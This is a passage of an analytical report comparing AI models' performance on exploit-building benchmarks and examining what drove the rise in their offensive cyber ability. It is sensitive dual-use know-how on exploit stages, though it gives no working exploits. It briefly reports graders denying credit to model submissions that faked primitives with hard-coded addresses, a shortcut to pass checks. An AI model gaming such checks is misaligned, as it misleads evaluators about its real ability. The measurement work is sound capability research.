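| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

Whether a test counts intended bugs or flags affects some comparisons more than others. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% on intended bugs but by only 8% on flags. Its total is about ten times Opus 4.6's on intended bugs and about six times on flags. OpenAI's progress looks faster on flags, where GPT-5.5's total is 3.2 times GPT-5.4's, compared with 2.2 times on intended bugs.

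Mistakes by ExploitGym's AI judge could also affect the scores. Wang and colleagues had experts check 58 successful runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while one based on Opus 4.6 twice credited the intended bug when the model had used another. Only the Opus 4.6 judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it made that mistake at the same rate in those runs, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrongly counted, too few to change any of the comparisons above.

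ExploitBench has a stricter rule for the exploit itself, which must work in three rounds with different memory layouts. An exploit that works only some of the time gets no credit. This is another reason its percentages should not be compared directly with ExploitGym's.

### Which comparisons hold up

| Comparison | Main weakness | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, original ExploitGym runs: 15 to 157 bugs | Extra instructions for Mythos Preview | A gain of roughly six to ten times at two hours |
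| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Firefox 147: 2 to 181 of 250 attempts | Possibly few distinct bugs | A very large gain on those bugs |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, original ExploitGym runs: 54 to 120 bugs | 36 refusals by GPT-5.4 | A gain of at least a third |
| Mythos Preview against eight public models, ExploitBench: 18 bugs to none | Best of three attempts | A clear lead |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's ExploitGym runs: 30.3% to 42.4% | Best effort setting for each model | A clear gain |
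| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, ExploitGym: 13.4% to 42.4% | Changed setup | A gain, probably nearer 16 points than 29 |
| Sonnet 4 to Opus 4, Anthropic's pwn suite: 3 to 5 of 9 | Too few challenges | Nothing firm |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, ExploitGym: 15 to 7 bugs | Early stopping and lower effort | Nothing about ability |
| o3 to GPT-5, OpenAI's CTF set | Rebuilt setup | Nothing firm |
| GPT-4 in 2024, Opus 4 in 2025 and Opus 4.6 in 2026, pwn: 3 of 39, 5 of 9 and 11 of 28 | Different tasks, attempts and harnesses | Probable improvement of unknown size |

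The estimate of a 16-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Astra uses the 26.0% that GPT-5.5 scored in OpenAI's own June test, and depends on OpenAI having kept that setup. The two series can't be joined by doubling all the original ExploitGym scores, or by applying any other single multiplier, because Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from four extra hours while Mythos Preview kept improving.

All valid comparisons of binary-exploitation scores involve models released between February and September 2026. That leaves about seven months of comparable results for estimating a growth rate, and even those come from more than one series.

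## Whether reasoning training caused a jump

Reasoning training probably helped models exploit software, but its arrival in late 2024 did not produce an immediate jump. It also cannot explain the largest recorded rise in complete exploits, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, because both models had reasoning training. How much of the overall rise it caused is unknown, because every available comparison also involves some other difference.

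Forecasts depend on what caused the rise. If it was the introduction of reasoning training, progress might now slow, because that was a one-time change. If the rise came from developers doing more reasoning training each year, or from better training in coding, it could continue for as long as they can keep increasing or improving that training.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who credits reasoning training with the rise in scores may mean any of three things:

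- Scores rose after reasoning-trained models appeared. Dated scores on an unchanged test are enough to check this.
- Models score higher when they reason at length during a test. Checking this requires running the same model with long reasoning on and off.
- Reasoning training caused the rise. Checking this requires two versions of one model that differ only in that training, and an estimate of how much of the rise the difference would explain.

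Nearly every leading model from 2025 onwards was reasoning-trained, so any later rise in solve rates would have followed the arrival of reasoning training, whatever caused it. Comparing the same model with long reasoning switched on and off doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because switching it off doesn't undo the training. The model may keep useful habits, such as checking its own work, even when it answers briefly, in which case the comparison would understate the effect. It could also overstate the effect, because a model that has learned to work at length may do unusually badly when it can't.

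### The rise came about a year after o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Most models still scored below 25% on Cybench at the end of that year, and Irregular dates the sharp rise to the second half of 2025. Any jump in binary exploitation probably came later, since Macaulay and colleagues list it as the category that remained difficult for AI the longest.

Some of the largest gains were between one reasoning model and a later one. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.9% of 37 Cybench challenges with ten attempts at each, and Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, solved 76.5%. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports a faster rise on OpenAI's CTF challenges, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

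A year's delay does not rule out reasoning training as a cause. Developers may have started with a little of it and added more with each model. Early reasoning models were also bad at using tools, and better reasoning is of limited use to an agent that can't reliably run commands. The original o1-preview could not call tools in the usual way, and the version of o1 that government evaluators tested in December 2024 had trouble with tool calls and formatting.

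### GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 on the same tests

Two sets of results from that period compare reasoning-trained models with other models available at the time. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested o1 before its release, and the US institute ran five models on all 40 Cybench challenges. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tested models on 14 flaws that the organizers of a US government competition had planted in the Nginx web server.

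| Model | Reasoning-trained | Cybench, one attempt | Cybench, ten attempts | HonestCyberEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 21.0% | 27.5% | 5 of 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | No | 26.2% | 32.5% | 6 of 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | No | 29.8% | 35.0% | 7 of 14 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 25.8% | 35.0% | 13 of 14 |
| o1 | Yes | 34.5% | 45.0% | 9 of 14 |

With ten attempts on Cybench, o1 solved all 11 challenges that GPT-4o solved and seven more. But o1-preview did no better than the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, so that training was not needed to reach o1-preview's score in late 2024.

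The gain was also mostly outside binary exploitation. The three challenges that only o1 solved were all cryptography. On one of Cybench's two pwn challenges, o1 succeeded in all ten attempts and GPT-4o in none. This gap may not be due to reasoning training, because another model succeeded in nine of ten attempts, and the models' averages suggest that it was the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No model solved the other pwn challenge.

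The British institute's own tasks gave a similar result. On vulnerability exploitation, o1's score was within the margin of error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and o1 solved no task that all the other models had failed. It failed all ten attempts at a beginner's task called "my first pwnie", while each version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it once in ten attempts. The tool-calling problems may have lowered o1's score, although the evaluators adapted their agent to reduce them.

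Early reasoning models look much better in HonestCyberEval. Ristea and Mavroudis gave each model the source files containing the flaw and named the kind of crash to cause. The model then wrote an input, saw the result and tried again, up to 15 times. o1-preview solved 13 challenges and GPT-4o solved 5, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. o1-preview also spent longer on its first input, averaging 77 seconds compared with 18 for GPT-4o.

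The results of the two tests may differ partly because HonestCyberEval requires almost no tool use. A model has to work out from the code which input would cause a crash, but it doesn't have to explore a system or manage a long series of commands. That suits a model that reasons well but handles tools badly. Poor tool handling might also explain why o1 scored below o1-preview, since o1 had to submit its inputs through a tool, while o1-preview could write them in an ordinary message. With only 14 flaws, that gap could also be due to chance.

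Reasoning training did not guarantee a good score. OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both running with reasoning on, each triggered 10 of the 14 flaws, but o1-mini triggered only one, the fewest of any model. (A figure caption in the paper gives o1-preview nearly 65%, contradicting the table and the text. The caption's percentages all fit counts out of 17, so it probably survives from an earlier version of the test.)

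Causing a crash is also only the first step in an exploit. HonestCyberEval is therefore evidence that early reasoning models were better at working out how to trigger a known flaw, but it does not show whether they were better at the later steps. Neither test isolates the effect of reasoning training, because o1 may also differ from GPT-4o in its data and other training.

### The same model with and without reasoning

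Closer comparisons exist for models from 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports Cybench results for several of them, from one run per challenge with a limit of 30 messages. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues ran four models on 300 randomly chosen tasks, with thinking on and off.

| Comparison | Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | Cybench | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
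| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Cybench | 4 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Qwen-3-8B, off and on | Cybench | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Qwen-3-32B, off and on | Cybench | 2 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | Cybench | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Qwen3-235B, off and on | CyberGym | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | CyberGym | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, off and on | CyberGym | 17.7% | 19.3% |
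| GPT-5, minimal and high | CyberGym | 7.7% | 22.0% |

The Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek rows come closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 share their bases with Qwen-2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, respectively. QwQ-32B also solved one more challenge than Qwen-2.5-72B, a model more than twice its size. But the reasoning models solved only three or six more challenges than their counterparts in a single run, the developers also changed other parts of the training, and the scores combine all types of challenges.

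Reasoning improved results in all nine comparisons, which is good evidence that it usually helps on these tests. The gains varied widely. On CyberGym, GPT-5 solved 43 more of the 300 tasks with reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved five more, a gain that could easily be chance.

Part of GPT-5's gain reflects its weak performance at the lowest reasoning setting. On the full CyberGym set, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 7.8%, below the 9.4% of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model without reasoning training. With high reasoning, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.1, but that difference includes the effect of OpenAI's other improvements between the two models. Wang and colleagues also allowed more output in thinking mode, so the comparison measures the combined effect of reasoning and the extra output.

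CyberGym is only indirect evidence about exploits, because it only tests whether a model can trigger a crash. Long reasoning might help more in the later stages of an exploit, which take more planning, or it might help less, because it does not reveal the hidden heap state that often stopped Fujiwara's agents.

### The jump in spring 2026

Mythos Preview built far more working exploits than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 built far more than GPT-5.4. All four models had reasoning training, so its introduction cannot explain these gains.

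Reasoning training could still have caused that, if Anthropic did much more of it or did it better. The cause could also have grown gradually, because an exploit has several stages and modest gains at each stage can multiply into an abrupt rise in finished exploits.

### Larger models and more practice at coding

GPT-4.5 is the best test of scale alone, because it was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in early 2025 and had no reasoning training. It solved 53% of high-school CTF challenges, 16% of university-level ones and 2% of professional ones, with 12 attempts at each, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*. It scored below o1 and the much cheaper o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities. On HonestCyberEval, it triggered seven flaws, two more than GPT-4o and six fewer than o1-preview.

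Scale without reasoning training therefore did little to raise these scores. The Llama models show the same pattern, with lower scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 each solved one Cybench challenge. Scale and reasoning training may work together, though. A larger model knows more about software, and reasoning training may teach it to use that knowledge. The poor score of the small o1-mini fits this explanation, but GPT-4.5 can't be used to test it because it had no reasoning training.

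Developers have also trained models heavily on agentic coding, in which the model edits files, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes, much as an exploit developer does. The direct evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested three open models that other researchers had specialized for software repair, and none scored above 2.0% on CyberGym despite strong results on repair tasks. This shows that narrow practice at fixing bugs doesn't transfer well, but because all three models were small, it doesn't show what broad coding training does for a frontier model.

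OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76% fits the coding explanation better. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long coding tasks, came only three months after GPT-5. OpenAI had already rebuilt its CTF harness by the time of GPT-5, so that change probably does not explain the gain. But Codex-Max presumably had more reasoning training too, and the published scores do not show how much of the gain came from each kind of training.

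### Harnesses

Better harnesses explain part of the rise up to 2025. Macaulay and colleagues conclude that in every benchmark they reviewed, putting a model in an agentic harness raised its score more than moving up one model generation did. On Cybench, o1-preview solved 10% of the challenges without hints in the original 2024 runs, and the American institute later measured 25.8% with one attempt. The institute allowed 100 messages per attempt, used a different agent and repaired some faulty challenges. Those changes raised o1-preview's score by more than the gap between GPT-4o's score and o1's.

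Once a model has a workable harness, the choice between harnesses may matter much less. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four harnesses, two for general coding and two for CTF challenges, and each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, so the harnesses differed more in which tasks they solved than in how many, though some of that difference is due to chance across four attempts.

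Differences in harnesses explain little of the spring 2026 jump. Mythos Preview's Firefox results came from the same container and task as Opus 4.6's. Lee and Brumley tried coaching and vendor tools, which changed most models' scores much less than Mythos Preview's tenfold gain on ExploitGym.

### Training aimed at security

Until 2025, Anthropic regarded Claude's ability to exploit software as a by-product of making a generally useful assistant. It then had a small research team make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model released two months earlier, on many security tasks. It scored 28.9% on CyberGym with a limit of $2 per task, which was a record at the time.

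Anthropic attributes this to its security work on weak evidence. It compared Sonnet 4.5 with earlier models and published no results for a Sonnet 4.5 without the extra training. The team also deliberately avoided improving advanced exploitation, so if the work raised exploit scores at all, it did so indirectly, by making the model better at understanding flaws.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In the system card, Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill at them probably comes from general improvement. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with the stronger Mythos 5.

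| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a control-flow hijack | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success, of 250 attempts | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox 147: full exploits, of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: exploits that run the model's own code | 2 | 99 | 132 |

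The ExploitBench row combines plain runs with runs in which the model was encouraged to keep trying, for a total of 410 attempts per model. Anthropic switched off its usual safeguards for these tests, so safety filters do not explain the differences.

Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is the more important result for explaining the rise. Full Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and ExploitBench exploits from two to 99. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, general improvement alone can produce a very large jump in exploit building. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most overall in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks, which fits the idea that coding training matters. Anthropic does not single out reasoning training, and Opus 4.8 also had reasoning training.

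Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 suggests that security training may also help. On OSS-Fuzz, the two models found crashes in almost the same share of targets, but Mythos 5 turned 13 crashes into control-flow hijacks and Opus 5 only four. On Firefox, Mythos 5 completed nearly every exploit that reached partial success, while Opus 5 completed 60% of its own.

The system card describes Opus 5 as nearly equal to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities on both tests, but only the OSS-Fuzz result supports this. In the Firefox test, Anthropic supplied the crashes, so partial success there measures early exploit work. Even the OSS-Fuzz result may hide a difference in ability, because if about 80% of the targets contained a flaw that current models could find, both models would have scored close to the maximum.

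The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in exploit building also depends on the test. Mythos 5 completed about 70% more exploits than Opus 5 on Firefox, but only a third more on ExploitBench. In the ExploitBench runs with encouragement, the two models reached an average of 10.8 and 10.1 out of 16 capabilities, respectively. Anthropic says Opus 5 approaches Mythos 5 on ExploitGym within the two-hour limit.

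SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the gap as a deliberate result of keeping offensive tasks out of Opus 5's training. The system card's cyber chapter describes the gap but does not attribute it to missing security training. The chapter also does not explain how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 had no security training either, something else must have caused the gap.

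Even if Mythos 5 did have such training, other differences between the models could contribute to the gap. Opus 5 is a cheaper model from a different line, and it may differ in size, data and amount of reinforcement learning. A model trained without a deliberate security focus also still sees security material, since public web pages include exploit write-ups and ordinary coding work includes memory bugs. Still, Opus 5 equals or beats Mythos 5 on several tests of general ability, including some in coding, so overall strength does not fully explain the gap. Security training is a plausible cause, and Anthropic could confirm or rule it out by describing how it trained Mythos 5.

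### An experiment that could separate the causes

A developer could settle much of this by training two copies of one base model, one with reasoning training and the other with the same amount of ordinary training on the same subjects. The developer would then test both on the same real bugs, in the same harness, with several attempts per bug and a range of token budgets. ExploitGym has enough bugs to detect a fairly small difference. Recording the stage at which each attempt stopped would show whether reasoning helps with leaks and primitives or mostly with finding and triggering bugs.

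Comparing two copies would measure only the effect of reasoning training by itself. To find out whether it works mainly in combination with agentic coding practice or security training, the developer would need eight versions, one for each combination of the three. That would be very expensive at the size of Mythos 5, and a smaller model might exploit so few bugs that even a large relative effect would be hard to detect. GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the original ExploitGym runs, exploited four.

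A cheaper option would be to use models that developers already have. Anthropic says it generally evaluates several snapshots of a model during training. It could publish exploit scores for those snapshots, along with how much reasoning, coding and security training each had received. If scores rose while Anthropic was training the model only on mathematics and general reasoning problems, that would be much stronger evidence that reasoning training caused the rise than any comparison between released models. If they rose only after Anthropic added coding or security tasks, reasoning training alone would be a poor explanation.

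## How reliably models build the intermediate steps of an exploit

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 browser-engine bugs in ExploitBench but used only 18 of them to run its own code. On a typical bug that it did exploit, it succeeded in two of three runs. On ExploitGym, it repeated only 45 of 157 exploits after researchers switched on defences. Models released since then score higher, but mostly on measures that don't separate the steps of an exploit.

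### Three meanings of reliability

Someone who predicts that agents will build exploits reliably could mean any of these:

- Breadth: the model succeeds on most bugs, not just a few convenient ones.
- Repeatability: the model succeeds on nearly every attempt at the same bug.
- Robustness: the model still succeeds when the program's normal mitigations are on.

A solve rate doesn't fully measure reliability. A model that scores 50% with one attempt per bug may exploit half the bugs every time, or all of them half the time. Given several attempts per bug, the first model would still exploit only half of them, while the second would probably exploit nearly all. Counting only the best of several attempts hides how often a model can repeat its success, and testing with mitigations off doesn't show whether its exploits would work with them on.

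To separate the three, researchers have to run a model several times on each bug with the defences on, which is expensive. Mythos Preview's 123 main runs on ExploitBench cost about $25,000.

### How ExploitBench checks each step

For each bug, Lee and Brumley give the model V8's source code, a short description and the patch, and allow three runs of 300 turns with the normal defences on. The grader checks 16 abilities, in five tiers:

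| Tier | Abilities | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | Run the function and the lines that the patch changed |
| Trigger | 3 | Make the vulnerable version crash or otherwise fail where the repaired one does not |
| Engine primitive | 4 | Locate and forge JavaScript objects, and read and write memory inside V8's sandbox |
| General primitive | 5 | Leak addresses outside the sandbox, and read and write memory anywhere in the process |
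| Control | 2 | Redirect the processor, then run code of the model's choosing |

Because the model has the patch, it can reach the right code mostly by reading, and Lee and Brumley treat that tier as a minimum.

The grader sets a fresh challenge each time to stop a model from faking a primitive by printing the expected answer or reusing an address that worked once. To check a read primitive, it stores a random number in memory, gives the model's code the location, and checks whether the code returns that number. To check code execution, it picks a random label and requires the exploit to attach it to the running program, which JavaScript can't do. Like a finished exploit, each ability counts only if it works in all three memory layouts.

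In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found that these checks denied credit to all 429 submissions that contained a hard-coded address, a common shortcut.

### Where models stopped

The table counts the bugs on which at least one of a model's three runs reached each tier.

| Model | Trigger | Engine primitive | General primitive | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
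| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle columns are somewhat generous. A model needs only one ability in a tier for the bug to count, so a single leaked address is enough for the general-primitive column. The model can also demonstrate its abilities in separate submissions, so those abilities may never have worked together. Code execution doesn't have this problem, because the exploit has to work as a whole.

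The public models mostly failed at the sandbox or before reaching it. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 bugs, turned about half of them into an engine primitive, and got past the sandbox on two. It redirected execution on one bug but did not run its own code on that bug in the standard setup.

Mythos Preview also lost more bugs at the sandbox than at any other step. Of the 35 bugs on which it had an engine primitive, it got past the sandbox on 21 (60%), and it completed 18 of those 21. Lee and Brumley say the model faced no such barrier because nearly every engine primitive led to a general one. But they calculated that rate only over the 21 bugs on which it got past the sandbox, which nearly guaranteed a high rate.

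The public models built their engine primitives mostly from type-confusion bugs in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. In these bugs, the engine treats one kind of data as another, and the relevant code is fairly self-contained. The public models built no primitives from bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs. Exploiting those bugs requires following several stages of translation and their timing. Mythos Preview had more successes, 18 in all, and they included both types of bug.

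It is less clear whether a longer limit would have helped. Lee and Brumley argue that the public models lacked the necessary reasoning, and they have good evidence, since the models' failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. They also say that each step took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own figures do not support this. Mythos Preview needed an average of 139 turns to build its first engine primitive and 206 to build its first general one. Given the second average, the 300-turn limit may well have ended some of its runs too early.

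### Repeated runs on the same bug

In Lee and Brumley's counts of individual runs, Mythos Preview built engine primitives more consistently than general primitives, which are harder to build. It built an engine primitive at least once on 35 bugs, and did so in 99 of the 105 runs on those bugs (94%). It built a general primitive at least once on 21 bugs, and did so in 41 of the 63 runs on those bugs (65%).

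The public models were also less consistent at the easier step of building an engine primitive. On the bugs where each model succeeded at least once, GPT-5.5 built one in 79% of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 70% and Opus 4.7 in 67%.

Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 bugs, with a median of two successful runs out of three per bug. It therefore succeeded in between 29 and 44 of all 123 runs, a single-attempt success rate of 24% to 36%. Its best-of-three score was 44%.

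All of these repeat rates are somewhat too high because they exclude bugs on which every run failed. A model with a 50% chance of success on each run would fail all three runs on one bug in eight. Excluding those bugs would raise its measured success rate to 57%.

Cheng and colleagues describe a bug whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. This is a single case, chosen because it was impressive. ExploitBench also tests each exploit on a fixed version of V8, so its results don't show how well the exploits would work against a target whose exact version the attacker doesn't know.

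### Scores for later models

Epoch AI's ExploitBench percentages show the average fraction of the benchmark's 16 abilities that a model reaches, not the share of bugs it exploits. Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 abilities, or 60%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, a vendor's blog post, reports that OpenAI's comparison table lists Mythos Preview at 74.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.5% and Mythos 5 at 78%. OpenAI apparently used another measure, since the 74.2% matches neither Mythos Preview's average of 60% nor the 44% of bugs it exploited. OpenAI may have counted the best of several runs, which would raise the average.

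If OpenAI's scores include partial progress, Sol's 73.5% does not necessarily mean that it exploited about three-quarters of the bugs. GPT-6 Astra must have achieved code execution on every bug to average 100%, though it may have needed several attempts at some of them.

The counts in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 are more useful here because they cover individual attempts. Mythos 5 ran its own code in 32% of them, within Mythos Preview's range of 24% to 36%, although Anthropic's total includes runs with encouragement. Average scores with encouragement were also close, at 10.8 abilities for Mythos 5 and 9.90 for Mythos Preview. So there is little sign that Mythos 5 performed much more consistently than Mythos Preview on these bugs.

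Open-weight models have improved since the spring. GLM-5.1 built engine primitives on only three ExploitBench bugs. Its successor, GLM-5.3, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, Epoch AI, 2026). The model started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and each exploit required one click from the victim. The six exploits show that the model can complete every stage, but they are weak evidence of how reliably it can do so.

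### Separate primitives in the Linux and Windows kernels

ExploitBench covers a single program. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced KEX-bench in September, which tests primitives in operating-system kernels. It has 45 tasks, 25 on Linux and 20 on Windows, based on 40 known bugs. Each task requires the agent to build one primitive, not a complete attack.

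As in ExploitBench, the checker picks a random value or address for each run, which prevents agents from faking a result. The agent has to read, change or jump to exactly that target, and it gets no credit for a crash. Jang and colleagues tested the Linux checkers with working exploits, fake results and deliberate faults, and all 324 test runs came out as expected.

Each agent had one session per task, with up to 200 tool calls on Linux or 300 on Windows. The agents received a description of the bug and its patch. In a second set of runs, they also received an example program that demonstrates the bug. The table shows tasks solved without the example, then with it.

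| Primitive | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak the kernel's base address (Linux) | 9 | 6, then 8 | 1, then 4 |
| Redirect the processor (Linux) | 6 | 3, then 5 | 2, then 2 |
| Read a heap block (Linux) | 6 | 3, then 6 | 1, then 4 |
| Overwrite a heap block (Linux) | 4 | 2, then 4 | 1, then 2 |
| Write to a chosen address (Windows) | 20 | 1, then 8 | 1, then 7 |
| All | 45 | 15, then 31 | 6, then 19 |

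Opus 4.6 was the strongest model tested, so these results predate Mythos Preview's generation and are weak evidence of what the best models could do by September. They are more useful for showing which steps models fail at.

On Linux, the models failed most often after triggering a bug but before controlling it. Without the example, Opus 4.6 triggered 21 of the 25 bugs and built the required primitive in 14 cases, while GPT-5.4 triggered 17 and built five. On Windows, most attempts failed earlier. Each model crashed the kernel in only five of 20 tasks without the example, so the gap between triggering and control, which Jang and colleagues emphasize throughout, is not the main reason for the low Windows scores.

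Unlike the Linux agents, the Windows agents had no source code and had to build a primitive that the Linux tasks do not include. The two groups also used different tools. The results therefore do not show that Windows itself is harder to exploit.

Opus 4.6 did surprisingly well on KEX-bench's heap tasks compared with Fujiwara's, where it solved none of seven. On KEX-bench, it solved five of ten without the example and all ten with it. Jang and colleagues gave the agent a kernel debugger and a library for allocating and releasing the monitored heap blocks, so it could see and control much more of the heap. This fits the idea that hidden state was a large part of the difficulty in Fujiwara's challenges. KEX-bench's heap tasks may also be easier because they end at a primitive, and the model may have read about the bugs during training. Only three of the 40 bugs are newer than the documented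 training cutoff of even one tested model.

The harness affected some primitives far more than others. With the example program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Most of the difference came from leaks, where it solved six of nine in Claude Code and none in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it made more attempts at those leaks but submitted fewer results to the checker. A low success rate at one step may therefore be due to how the harness manages the work rather than what the model understands.

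### Breadth and repeatability can move in opposite directions

Jang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 through the whole test five more times, always with the example program.

| Measure | Linux, 25 tasks | Windows, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in each run | 10, 10, 8, 10, 13 | 5, 6, 5, 3, 5 |
| Average success per attempt | 41% | 24% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 21 | 7 |
| Success per attempt on those tasks | 49% | 69% |

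On Linux, GPT-5.4 could solve most tasks, but it failed a typical one about half the time. On Windows, it solved seven tasks fairly consistently and never solved 13 others.

Running the model five times would therefore help an attacker a lot with a Linux target, but much less with a Windows one. If all 20 Windows tasks had been equally difficult, a 24% success rate would have produced about 15 solved tasks after five runs, not seven. The revised prompt for Windows gave more practical instructions, which may have raised the scores, but it was the same in all five runs.

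A higher call limit may help with some of the remaining tasks. When the researchers doubled the limit to 600 calls for five failed Windows tasks and told the agent to persist, it solved one of them, on call 317.

Newer models are considerably better at triggering Windows bugs. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that a Mythos model crashed the Windows kernel with 18 of 21 bugs that became public after its training cutoff. It built eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. On Firefox, it built eight working exploits from 18 security patches. Like Opus 4.6 on Linux, the model triggered most of the Windows bugs but completed far fewer exploits.

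### Success with mitigations on

The broadest evidence on robustness comes from ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues had each model retry its successful exploits with mitigations on. The application tasks used address randomization and stack canaries, while the V8 tasks used address randomization and the heap sandbox. The kernel tasks used randomized kernel addresses and tighter limits on which kernel features an ordinary program could reach.

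| Model | Applications | V8 | Kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 | 45 of 157 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 | 21 of 120 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 54 (6%) |

The other four models each exploited between 4 and 15 bugs with the defences off, but none repeated any of those exploits with the defences on.

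The stronger models kept a larger share of their successes when mitigations were turned on, so testing with mitigations off understates the gap between models. Mythos Preview had about 30% more successes than GPT-5.5 with mitigations off and more than twice as many with them on.

Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 exploits with the sandbox on, while GPT-5.5 kept 11%. This agrees well with ExploitBench, which found that Mythos Preview often got past the sandbox and GPT-5.5 rarely did. The two tests use different scoring and time limits, so neither result is likely to be an accident of the setup. In the kernel, however, GPT-5.5 kept eight exploits and Mythos Preview only three.

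Chance accounts for part of the drop, though nobody measured how much. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview could typically repeat two-thirds of its successes. If the same were true on ExploitGym, it would have repeated about 105 of its 157 successes with the defences off. By this rough estimate, the defences stopped about 60 of those 105, or more than half.

The 45 successes are 5% of all 898 bugs, and GPT-5.5's 21 are about 2%. Both figures are lower limits on the share of bugs the models could exploit with the defences on, because the researchers did not retry bugs that a model had failed to exploit at first.

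### How small gains at each stage add up

Suppose an exploit has n stages and a model completes each one with probability p, whatever happened at the others. The model finishes the exploit with probability p^n. For five stages:

| Success at each stage | Finished exploits |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |

Raising the success rate at each stage from 60% to 70% increases the share of exploits finished by nine percentage points, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases that share by 26 points. If the rate at each stage started at 60% and rose by ten points with each new model, the share of exploits finished would rise from 8% to 59% over three generations. Someone who saw only the finished exploits might think the models had suddenly acquired a new ability.

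To finish nine in ten five-stage exploits, a model has to succeed about 98% of the time at every stage. A single weak stage also limits the total. A model that never fails at four stages but succeeds half the time at the fifth will finish half its exploits.

In Anthropic's Firefox test, the share of attempts with at least partial success rose about fivefold from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, from 15% to 84%. The share of those attempts that became full exploits rose about sixteenfold, from 5% to 86%. Multiplied together, these increases account for the ninetyfold rise in full exploits.

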